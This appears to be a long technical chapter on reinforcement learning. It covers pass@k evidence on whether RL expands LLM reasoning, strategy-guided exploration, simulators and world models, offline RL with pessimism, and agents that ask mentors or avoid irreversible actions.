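The method still needs many attempts at the same task. In one experiment in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the longest run had 450 training steps, with eight attempts at each of 128 problems per step. That makes about 460,000 attempts, or 230 for each of the 2,000 training problems. A wrong answer to a maths problem does no harm, and the model can try the problem again. A model can also draft a hundred replies to a customer, but the customer responds only to the one that somebody sends.

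### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts score 0, their average is 0, and so is every advantage. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such a group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. The same is true when all eight attempts succeed, but then there is little left to learn.

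With a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success. Larger groups help, since 47% of groups of 64 contain at least one. But with a success rate of 1 in 10,000, even groups of 64 almost always contain none.

When every answer in a group fails, the failed answers don't become less probable either, so the next group will probably contain similar ones. The model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. An agent with an optimistic table would at least lower the entries for the actions it had tried and move on to others.

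### What success in k attempts measures

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. Estimating it from exactly k attempts gives a noisy result, so researchers make a larger number of attempts, n, and count the successes, c. For each problem they then calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and the fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen attempts all fail. With two successes in ten attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

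Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Its pass@1 is 11% and its pass@256 is nearly 100%. If training raises its success on A to 90% but makes it stop solving B, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

A high pass@k can include lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues checked for these by reading the starting model's reasoning on 25 school-level maths problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning.

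Pass@k also depends on the number of attempts allowed. A language model normally gives every text at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would solve any problem whose answer fits within its length limit. A claim that a model "can't" solve a problem therefore only means that it didn't solve it in a limited number of attempts, such as 256.

### New abilities or sharper old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or mainly makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Yue and colleagues found the second effect in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on maths problems:

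| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, a single attempt was four times as likely to succeed on the training problems, but 256 attempts solved slightly fewer problems than before. Five other training algorithms gave similar results. In a separate test on 30 competition problems, a trained model solved 19. Its starting model had solved the same 19 and four others.

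Yue and colleagues suggest that the starting model both guides and limits the search. Training can only reinforce texts that the model samples, and in such a large space, most texts unlike its usual ones are nonsense and score zero. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did raise its success rate at every k they tested.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In another small model, much of the early improvement came from formatting. Strengthening internal signals linked to step breaks and answer markers raised the untrained model's accuracy from 5% to 19% under a grader that required the right format, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. A further 2,000 training steps improved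 the reasoning itself, raising accuracy from 30% to 41% when the grader ignored format.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover for a 14-billion-parameter model. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points, but the starting model scored higher with 64 attempts. The test cost three dollars and covered only one trained model, so it adds only a little to the evidence.

Most of the evidence for new abilities comes from agents that take several steps and react to what they find. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the starting model solved 77 within 64 attempts per question, and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. A third version, which learned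 by imitating expert searches for the same training questions, solved 73.

The gain from 77 to 81 came from solving five new questions and losing one. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On 100 maths problems without the search tool, three were newly solved and three were lost. The comparison with imitation is more convincing, because the reinforcement-learning agent solved nine questions that the imitator didn't, and the imitator solved only one that the agent didn't.

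*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for another search agent. The trained agent's best result from two attempts was better than the starting model's best from sixteen. But sixteen is a small number of attempts, and in the maths experiments the starting models often caught up only after tens or hundreds.

In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues first used a teacher's solutions to 20 problems that the model rarely or never solved, then applied reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points across five starting models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. The result shows that a little outside help can make hard problems learnable, but not that reinforcement learning could have done this alone.

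The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because greater reliability at each step can give a model what is in effect a new ability on long tasks. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it in about 35% of attempts. Zhai and colleagues themselves conclude that training shifted their agent towards strategies it already had, and mostly improved how it used the information it found.

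### Varying the plan instead of the wording

If the starting model never succeeds, it needs more varied attempts. The usual way to get them is to raise the *temperature*, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. But this may change only the wording of an action. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to change a file's type on a phone. With ordinary sampling, the agent tapped slightly different points on the file name, when it needed to open a menu next to the name.

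In this method, the model writes a short strategy before each action. The method uses a high temperature for strategies so that they vary, and a lower one for actions so that the agent carries out each strategy carefully. After a failure, the prompts for some later attempts include the failed strategy and an instruction to criticise it and try something different. The model can also base new strategies on successful ones.

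The method was tested on 606 hard programming problems. The starting model solved 69% of them at least once in 2,048 attempts, and doubling the number of attempts didn't raise that figure. With a single attempt, the success rate was 73% for this method and 64% for the best competing training method. This is strong evidence of new abilities, because the method used no teacher and the starting model was allowed so many attempts.

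| Success in one attempt on new tasks | Starting model | GRPO | Strategy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Using a phone | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Tidying a simulated home | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Using apps through code | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

The method depends on the model's ability to generate useful strategies. It barely helped a model with 600 million parameters, whose success rate stayed close to zero. Writing a strategy before every step also slows the agent down.

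In *Prompt Driven Exploration*, Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026) vary the instruction instead. When they told a simulated robot arm to close a microwave, it picked up a mug and never closed the door. A second model used the failed attempts to propose new instructions, such as "push on the microwave door until it shuts". With that wording, the arm sometimes closed the door without any change to its parameters. Reinforcement learning could then build on those successes.

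The reward still depends on the original task, so an odd instruction is useful if it helps the robot succeed. Training gradually returns to the original wording, because that is the only instruction the robot will receive once deployed. On three tasks with a real robot, the method tripled the average success rate in under an hour.

An agent can also explore without training. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) ask the model for a list of possible actions and remove any the agent has already tried in the same situation. They score each remaining action by how probable its tokens are on average, and lower the score if some tokens are much less probable than others. The agent then chooses an action at random, favouring high scores by an adjustable amount.

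The first test consisted of 500 repeated choices between options with unknown success rates. At temperatures of 0.7 and below, an ordinary language model had a regret of 90, because it usually settled on a poor option. Raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced the regret to 35, and the method reduced it to 29. A classical bonus method had a regret of 18, so a language model is a poor choice when the options fit in a short list. The method is more useful when actions are sentences. In a text game about cooking, it raised one model's score from 31% to 46%.

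In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let an agent explore an unfamiliar simulated environment for up to 100 steps without a goal. The agent then writes a summary of what it found, receives a task and uses the summary to carry it out. The researchers found that agents trained only to complete tasks tended to stop exploring early or keep returning to familiar places.

To correct this, they alternate ordinary training with exploration training, in which the reward is the share of checklist items (such as rooms, objects and possible interactions) that the agent discovers. An agent that finds 12 of 20 items scores 0.6. Because the score gives partial credit, attempts in a group can score differently even if none finds every item. This training improved both exploration and later performance on tasks. But it requires somebody to prepare the checklists and an environment where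 100 uninformed steps do no lasting harm.

### Acting outside text

A language model can control a machine by writing programs for it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this on a simulated robot with 29 joints, which would have about 7 × 10¹³ possible actions even with only three settings per joint. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details.

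OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part on a conveyor. Five practice runs would be far too few to fill a Q-table for any of these tasks, so most of the skill must have come from earlier training.

That competence was uneven. Across all the models, only five of 90 attempts to load a dish into a dishwasher succeeded, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Anthropic also found that its models mostly failed when they had to control the robot's joints directly, but completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot.

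### Checking whether the starting model is good enough

A designer can estimate coverage before training by sampling many attempts at each task. Cai and colleagues sample up to 256 attempts per task, count the attempts needed for the first success, and average this count over three repetitions. The table below shows roughly how often a group of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures, assuming the success rate is one divided by that average.

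| First success, on average | Groups of eight that would teach the model something |
|---|---|
| Attempt 2 to 8 | 66% to 99% |
| Attempt 9 to 32 | 22% to 61% |
| Attempt 33 to 256 | 3% to 22% |
| None in 256 attempts | Probably fewer than 9% |

If most tasks are in the first two rows, ordinary training is likely to work. For tasks in the third row, larger groups or more varied strategies may help. If most are in the last row, Cai and colleagues advise mixing in easier tasks, because training on the hardest ones alone would produce too many groups in which every attempt fails.

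The 256 failures in the last row don't prove that a task is impossible for the model, because a model with a 1% success rate has about an 8% chance of failing that many times in a row. If the failures all follow the same plan, it is worth asking the model for several different strategies and sampling again.

A strict grader may make coverage look too low by rejecting correct answers that are in the wrong format, and a grader that checks only the final answer may accept guesses. Reading a few dozen attempts, including the rare successes, should reveal either problem. For a long task, it also helps to measure success at each stage, because one weak stage can make a capable model fail every time.

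## Practising in simulators, learned models and past records

A language model can try the same maths problem hundreds of times because a wrong answer does no harm. When a real attempt is expensive or can't be repeated, an agent can instead practise in a simulator, practise with the predictions of a model learned from data, or learn from records of other people's decisions. It then uses only the finished policy in the real world.

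In each case, the agent learns the best behaviour for the substitute. That behaviour is good in reality only if the substitute matches reality closely enough where the decision matters.

### Simulators

A simulator is a program that calculates the next state and the reward for any action the agent tries. According to Jiang (2024), in *Rethinking the theoretical foundation of reinforcement learning*, a simulator provides unlimited data, decisions without real consequences and an easy way to evaluate a new strategy. It can also start a run in a rare situation, such as just after a machine fault, so the agent doesn't have to wait for one to occur. The designer trains the agent in the simulator with any suitable method and then copies the policy to the real machine.

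Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, shows how well practising in simulation can work. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* reports that the eight-jointed robot learned its control policy entirely in simulation. Sony AI says the training began from situations captured in recorded play. In April 2025, Ace beat elite players but lost to professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace won matches against seven ranked professionals, including the world number 26, between February and April 2026.

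No two rallies are exactly alike, so Ace succeeds in situations that never recur. But the same physics governs every rally, engineers can measure it, and a lost point does no damage. Sony AI could therefore keep checking its simulator against real matches.

Other tasks are harder to simulate. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the *performance gap*, the difference in how well a policy does in each. Simulators simplify how objects deform and slip on contact, and usually ignore wear. Few model batteries, although a drop in voltage immediately reduces the force a motor can deliver. A robot that practised a jump with constant power could therefore land short in reality.

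More practice can't correct an omission like this. Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 per step with a fast gait and 0.95 with a slow one, and γ = 0.99. In the simulator, the fast gait is worth 100 and the slow one 95. In reality, the fast gait has a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of permanently breaking a leg, which reduces its value to about 91. An agent with a perfect Q-table for the simulator therefore picks the wrong gait. A 3,000-step test on the real robot would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem, but only by breaking its leg.

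Aljalbout and colleagues also warn that an agent can exploit errors in a simulator. If a simulated gripper can hold a cup by one edge without slipping, training may favour that grip because it is quick.

A common precaution is *domain randomisation*. The program draws uncertain quantities, such as friction and mass, from a plausible range for each run, so the agent has to find behaviour that works across that range. This protects only against differences that somebody thought to include, and it can make the agent more cautious than the real task requires.

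The remaining gap between simulated and real performance varies even between policies for the same task. *HuGo* (2026) tested the three policies with the best simulated results on each of two humanoid tasks, running each policy 15 times on a real robot. The best policy succeeded in 93.3% of trials on one task and 66.7% on the other, close to the simulated rates. Some of the other policies did worse than in simulation, mainly because contact differed and the real robot followed small movement commands less reliably. In *MATE* (2026), a humanoid handing over a bottle succeeded in nine of ten simulated trials and seven of ten real ones.

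Training in simulation can also work better than training on a small amount of real experience. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compared a humanoid policy trained on a large set of simulated demonstrations with one trained on 100 real demonstrations. In real settings that the real demonstrations did not cover, the policy trained on simulated data succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the other.

### Learned models of the world

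If nobody can write down the rules of an environment, a neural network can learn to predict what happens next from recordings. Researchers call such a network a *world model*. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used one to train an agent called Dreamer 4 to play the video game Minecraft. The method has three stages:

1. Train a network on 2,541 hours of human play to predict each video frame from the earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
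2. Train the same network to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards.
3. Let the agent act inside the network's predictions, starting from recorded situations, and reinforce the actions that lead to better predicted results than expected.

The agent did not play the real game during training. Hafner and colleagues then tested it in 1,000 one-hour games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond. Another agent, which was built on a large pretrained model and only imitated the recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Practice inside the predictions therefore improved on imitation alone, but a 0.7% success rate at finding diamonds is useful only if the agent can play many games.

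The method relies on the predictions being accurate wherever the agent goes during practice. This is harder to achieve than good average accuracy, because training searches for whatever the model rates highly. Suppose an agent has a million possible plans, of which ten are excellent. The model correctly rates all ten as excellent, but it also gives that rating to 0.1% of the others, or about 1,000 plans. Its ratings are right for 99.9% of plans, yet only about 1% of the plans it rates as excellent really are. More actions give the agent more opportunities to find such mistakes.

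To reduce this risk, Hafner and colleagues penalised the agent in the third stage for moving far from the imitation policy, which kept it near situations that the model had seen. They also trained the predictions on a representative sample of play, because training on selected successes could have made the predictions too optimistic.

A person playing inside the model's predictions could complete 14 of 16 tasks, compared with five in the best earlier model tested. But the model used only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed. An agent can't properly rehearse a decision if its outcome depends on something the model no longer retains.

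*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) uses 210 simulated control tasks to study where such predictions fail. It identifies three kinds of error: the model may draw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one, ignore the agent's action, or predict an impossible event, such as a lost ball jumping back into play. All three were most common where there was little training data.

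They also found three warning signs that can be measured without knowing the right answer. One is how much the predictions vary when the model starts from different random noise. Each sign's correlation with the actual prediction error was about 0.8 in absolute value.

Such signals can guide the collection of more data. On ten new tasks, the original model with improved sampling scored an average of 0.28 out of 1. After 50 real runs per task in places where the signal was high, the score rose to 0.33, compared with 0.36 after 50 runs by an expert. Like other ways of exploring, this method is unsuitable where an untried action could do permanent damage.

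World models can also predict text. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language agent trained on 1,000 model-generated runs performed as well as one trained on 1,000 real runs.

### Past records

Some environments are too hard to simulate because they involve people. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials, online education and recommendations as examples. But hospitals and websites often have records of past decisions, and *offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on such records without new trials.

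The simplest procedure is to run Q-learning's update repeatedly on the recorded steps and then take the action with the largest Q-value. But if an action isn't in the records, its Q-value is only a guess, which the agent can't test before the real decision.

An action with only one or two examples causes a similar problem. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions, A and B, whose rewards have true averages of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the records contain 999 examples of A and one of B, and that one example happened to earn 1.4.

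Plain averaging picks B. A single example of B beats A's average about 16% of the time, so this error isn't rare. More examples of A wouldn't help, because the error comes from having only one example of B.

The remedy is *pessimism*, which subtracts a penalty from each average:

penalty = √( 2 ln(4A/δ) / n )

Here A is the number of actions, n is the number of examples of the action in question, and δ is the chance of failure the designer accepts. With two actions and δ = 0.1, the penalty is 2.96/√n.

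| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 999 | 1 |
| Average reward in the records | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Penalty | 0.09 | 2.96 |
| Average minus penalty | 0.91 | −1.56 |

A pessimistic method picks A. It would pick wrongly only if the single example of B had a reward above about 3.87, which happens about once in 18,000 times.

The penalty has the same form as the bonus for rarely tried actions, but the opposite sign. A bonus makes sense if the agent can try the action and learn from the result. If the next choice is the one that counts, a penalty makes sense instead.

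Pessimism can also lead to choosing a worse action. If B's true average were 1.4, the method would still pick A until the records contained 36 examples of B averaging 1.4. The formula also assumes that rewards vary by a known amount around their average, so it doesn't protect against a rare, enormous loss that is missing from the records.

### What the records must cover

Pessimism needs little data about bad actions. Suppose each action's true average lies within its penalty of its recorded average. The chosen action is then worth at least its penalised score, which is its recorded average minus its penalty. That score is at least as high as the best action's penalised score, which is at most two penalties below the best action's true value. The loss is therefore at most twice the best action's penalty, however poorly the records cover the other actions. With plain averaging, a rarely tried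 bad action can be chosen because its recorded average happens to be too high.

Increasing the number of actions from two to a million raises ln(4A/δ) from 4.4 to 17.5, so the learner needs only about four times as many examples of the best action for the same guarantee. For the ten-digit door code, the agent could use the code that worked in the records, because somebody else has already done the search.

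For a task with many steps, Chen and colleagues measure coverage by dividing each state-action pair's share of the best policy's discounted time by its share of the records. The largest of these ratios is the coverage coefficient, C. If the best policy spends 10% of its discounted time on a pair that makes up 1% of the records, C is at least 10. If that pair is missing from the records, C is infinite.

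With S states, a pessimistic method needs about SC/((1−γ)³ε²) recorded steps to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 1,000 states, C = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁹ steps. The formula doesn't include the number of actions. With a simulator instead of records, a million actions per state and the same number of states, γ and ε, the general limit from the first check is 10¹⁴ samples.

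With pessimism, the records need to cover only the good policy's own path, whereas the standard guarantees without it require them to cover every policy the learner might choose. Jiang and Xie show how demanding this is with a branching tree in which every sequence of actions leads somewhere different. Ten actions and ten steps give ten billion paths, and no dataset can devote more than one ten-billionth of its runs to every path. With pessimism, if 1% of the recorded runs follow the best path, C is at most 100, whatever the other runs contain.

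Even if the records do not cover the best policy, the guarantee still applies to any other policy they cover well. A hospital's records might therefore be enough to learn a policy as good as its best doctor's, but not to tell whether an untested treatment would be better.

A formula that generalises can relax the coverage requirement. Jiang and Xie show that with linear features, the records need to cover only the directions in feature space that the good policy uses. Records of a valve at 30% and 50% may then be enough to judge a setting of 40%. This requires a formula that can represent every target the updates produce, which the records alone can't guarantee.

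All these results also assume that the recorded state includes everything that affected both the decision and its outcome. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked strong, and nobody recorded how they looked, the drug will seem better than it is. More records shrink the penalty but leave this error unchanged.

Even with good coverage, errors can still build up over a long task, as they did in the experiments by Park and colleagues.

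Checking a new policy against old records is difficult too. The most direct method uses only runs where every recorded action is the one the new policy would have chosen. If a task has 20 decisions with two options each, and the recorded choices were random, only about one run in a million qualifies. Methods based on Q-values can also use runs that match in part, but they depend on assumptions about the formula for those values that are hard to check.

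### Decisions without precedent

A decision that can be made only once can still resemble decisions other people have made. A surgeon operates on each patient once, but other surgeons have performed the same operation thousands of times. Simulators, learned models and past records can all help with such a decision because the relevant experience already exists. They help least when nobody has taken the action in similar circumstances.

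By the two-world argument, the existing data may fit both a world where the untried action brings lasting reward and one where it leads to a trap. Someone building a simulator has to decide which outcome to program, and a million practice runs then only reproduce that assumption. A learned model predicts whichever outcome its training favours. Past records contain no examples of the action, so a pessimistic learner avoids it if there is a familiar alternative. If every option is untried, they all get the lowest possible score and the learner has no basis for choosing between them.

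Hafner and colleagues tested how well a learned model generalises. They gave it videos of all three regions of Minecraft but supplied the players' actions for only one. In the other two, it still achieved about 76% to 80% of the improvement that the missing actions would have brought. When they left out the videos of one region altogether, its predictions there were poor. The model could therefore apply familiar actions in a new region only if it had been trained on video of that region.

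A new decision may also consist of familiar parts. Before a spacecraft's first landing on another planet, engineers can test its parachute, engine and sensors separately, and a simulator can combine the results. The effects of the parts on one another remain untested, as does any condition on the planet that nobody has measured.

### Tests to run before trusting the practice

1. Count the real examples behind the decisive step. If there are none, the predicted result comes entirely from assumptions, and somebody should write those down and examine them.

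2. Compare predictions with known real outcomes for the actions that the final policy actually takes. Average accuracy over all actions can hide the errors that the agent has learned to exploit.

3. Vary each uncertain quantity over its plausible range. If the preferred action changes, measure that quantity before acting.

4. Give a learned model the wrong actions. Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions and treat the model as ignoring them if its prediction error rises by less than 10%.

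5. Train several models from different random starting points and compare their predictions for the decisive step. Disagreement is a reason to stop. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on the same data can share the same gap.

6. Remove every example of a familiar action, train again, and check whether the practice still predicts that action's known result. This is the nearest available test of how well the method handles an action that is truly new.

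7. If some real trials are harmless, run several policies in both places. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) did this with five robot policies on 45 layouts. Simulation ranked them in the same order as reality, but every policy scored higher in simulation. A simulator like that can help to choose between policies, but its success rates are too optimistic.

The number of real trials also limits what a good result can show. In *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026), a policy trained entirely in simulation succeeded in 21 of 24 trials on real robot arms. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 69% to 96%. Either rate may be good enough for a robot that can pick up a dropped object and try again, but even 96% leaves a 1 in 25 chance of failure when a single attempt must succeed.

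## Deciding when the real action cannot be undone

Even after extensive practice, an agent may face an irreversible choice that its experience doesn't cover. It can ask someone who knows more, or keep to actions it has good reason to think are safe. Researchers have proved guarantees for both approaches, but only under assumptions that are hard to meet.

### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

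Plaut and colleagues study an agent that starts with no knowledge, gets no resets and may never see the same state twice. At any step it can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the present state. On each step, the agent does the following:

1. A learning algorithm proposes an action, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. Among the unfamiliar states where the agent asked for help, it finds the nearest one in which the mentor chose that same action.
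3. If that state is further away than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks at random from time to time, even in familiar states, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

Suppose the algorithm in a self-driving car proposes overtaking a tractor. The car looks for a similar road on which the mentor overtook. A similar road on which the mentor stayed behind doesn't count, because it provides no evidence that overtaking is safe.

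Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the share of steps on which it needs help approaches zero. They believe this is the first such guarantee for worlds with traps and infinitely many states.

### What the guarantee assumes

The mentor must be available at every step and follow a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. The proof also requires either some randomness in the next state or a stricter limit on the class of policies.

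The measure of similarity has to reflect risk. Let μ(s,a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action in s. The assumption, called *local generalisation*, is that for any two states s and s′,

|μ(s,m(s)) − μ(s,m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s,s′)

If the constant L is 0.1 and the two states are 0.05 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other adds at most half a percentage point to the risk.

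Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good distance measure has to place the two far apart, even though they look almost the same. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it does need exact distances to its earlier states.

### How few mistakes become little regret

An example world with one dimension and a million time steps shows how the proof's three steps fit together. The example sets L and the other constants to 1 and leaves out logarithms.

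A learner that saw the mentor's answer after every step would make very few wrong predictions, because one of the policies it considers is the mentor's. This learner asks the mentor on only about 3.2% of steps, chosen at random, so it makes about 32 times as many wrong predictions.

The familiarity check limits the harm from each mistake. When the agent acts alone, the mentor has already chosen the same action in a state within the threshold distance of the current one, which is 0.001 here. A wrong action therefore adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe, and 32 wrong actions add at most about 0.032.

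Avoiding catastrophe doesn't guarantee a high reward, since an agent that never moved might avoid many dangers and earn nothing. But the agent never observes which outcomes count as catastrophic, so the limit on added risk holds for every definition that satisfies local generalisation. The proof uses a definition that includes drifting away from the states the mentor would reach. If the total added risk is 0.032 and a catastrophe can reduce the reward by at most a million units, the regret is at most about 32,000.

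### Why the guarantee becomes weak

For a state described by n numbers, regret and questions over T steps both grow as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

up to constants and logarithms. The exponent is 3/4 for one dimension and 21/22 for ten.

| | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in a million steps | 32,000 | 534,000 |
| Share of those steps | 3.2% | 53% |
| Steps until the share falls to 10% | 10,000 | 10²² |
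| Steps until the share falls to 1% | 10⁸ | 10⁴⁴ |

At 1,000 steps a second, 10²² steps would take about 300 billion years. The regret bound shrinks at the same rate, so with ten dimensions it still allows the agent to lose about half of the available reward over a million steps.

The reason is the same as for the grid of valve settings in the first check. Covering a ten-dimensional space at a distance of 0.001 could take 10³⁰ questions, so the agent has to use a much looser threshold, about 0.28 for a million steps, and each mistake can then do far more harm. Plaut and colleagues note that a 2012 bound for worlds without traps has the same exponent, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the number of dimensions rather than the traps.

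These figures are worst-case bounds for an agent that starts with no knowledge and learns only from its questions. Plaut and colleagues expect a set of earlier examples would improve the bounds considerably. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because detecting unfamiliar states reliably is a major open problem.

### A smaller world and a weaker advisor

Kosoy had earlier proved a guarantee for an agent that considers a finite list of hypotheses in a world with finitely many states. Each hypothesis describes both how the world works and what the advisor might do in each state. The advisor never enters a trap, so any action they sometimes take is safe.

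The agent chooses its actions by a form of posterior sampling. Before acting alone, it checks that the advisor would sometimes take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If any hypothesis fails this test, the agent hands the decision to the advisor. In the two-world problem from the second check, the agent needs to do this only once, because the advisor's choice reveals which world the agent is in.

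Kosoy proves that regret grows as h^(3/4) and the number of questions as h^(1/4), where h is the effective horizon. Ignoring constants, an effective horizon of a million steps gives a regret of about 32,000 but only about 32 questions.

Both bounds, however, contain the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so increasing the list from 10 to 1,000 makes them at least 1,000 times larger. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, which shrinks as h^(−1/4) and is about 3% in the example. It can therefore stop guarding against a trap to which it still assigns a small probability.

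Kosoy's agent can become much better than its advisor. Suppose an advisor picks the best action 10% of the time and otherwise picks harmless but useless ones. An agent that always asked the advisor would do equally badly, but Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible reward as its horizon grows. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will do nearly as well as its mentor, but they allow the mentor to make fatal mistakes, while Kosoy's advisor must never make one.

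### Keeping to actions known to be safe

An agent can also judge safety without an advisor if it has a reliable limit on how much the results of similar actions can differ. Suppose a pipe bursts above 8 bar, and the pressure changes by at most 0.1 bar for each percentage point that a valve opens. At 40% the pressure is 5 bar, so every setting from 10% to 70% must be safe. If the agent then tries 70% and measures 6 bar, it can safely go up to 90%, but if it measures 7.9 bar, it can go only to 71%.

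Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause's rover extends its set of safe actions in a similar way. But such an agent may never find the best action. If settings between 72% and 75% burst the pipe, the agent can't reach a better setting at 80%, even if jumping straight there would be safe.

Trying a small version of an action first is least useful for all-or-nothing decisions. An agent can open a valve slightly further to see what happens, but deleting a customer's account has no smaller version to try, so the agent needs other evidence about whether the deletion can be undone.

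### Learning which actions can be undone

The order of events provides some of that evidence. In recordings of a kitchen, a glass goes from intact to broken but never back, while a drawer goes from open to closed and back again.

In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) train a neural network to predict which of two observations from the agent's own experience came first. If the network can't do better than chance, the change from one to the other is probably reversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) describes a simpler version that counts how often each of two states comes first within a fixed number of steps.

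For each action, the method estimates how likely the original state is to come after the new one when both appear in the same run. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that this score is at least half the probability that the agent returns. A score of 0.05 therefore means the chance of returning is at most 10%.

That result depends on how the agent behaves. If a robot has never learned to open drawers, closing one will look irreversible. Proving that no behaviour could reverse an action is much harder. For an epsilon-greedy agent with ten actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, the score must be below 5 in 10 million to rule out a return within three steps.

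Grinsztajn and colleagues use the estimates in two ways. Their exploration method subtracts reward for changes that look irreversible, but the agent still makes them if the benefit is large enough. Their control method rejects any action that does not look reversible enough and draws again until it finds one that does. In small artificial tasks, these methods learned policies that never failed, even without access to the task's reward.

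The network still has to learn from examples of irreversible events, and someone may have to cause some of these events, such as breaking a glass, to supply the examples. Training on existing recordings can let the control method avoid such actions from its first real step, but it can't be expected to recognise a kind of accident that is missing from the recordings.

Time order also can't show whether an agent is already stuck. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) gives the example of an object that has fallen to the floor, out of a robot's reach. Successive images of it are identical, as they would be if it were resting safely on the table. The network may detect the fall, but not that the robot can no longer continue.

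### Turning back or calling for rescue

An agent can learn to return to its starting state as well as to do its task. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train a second policy for the return. If this policy's estimated value indicates that the agent is about to enter a state it can't return from, the agent stops the task early. In their experiments, this reduced manual resets and moves into such states.

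Shaik and Venkataraman tested this method and several others in worlds where they could adjust how much of the space was a trap. In one world, a force stronger than the agent's motors pulls it into a sink. With the largest sink, agents trained without resets, including those using the method by Eysenbach and colleagues, ended up trapped in almost every test. When the researchers weakened the force enough for agents to escape, none stayed trapped.

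A simulated robot arm had similar trouble moving objects near the edge of a table. As its targets got closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with an object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. Adding a shelf within reach to catch falling objects reduced this share to zero, even though objects left the table just as often.

If people can repair the damage, the agent can ask for help when it needs it, so they don't have to keep watching it. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train a network to recognise irreversible states. When the network classifies the agent's state as probably irreversible, the agent requests a reset.

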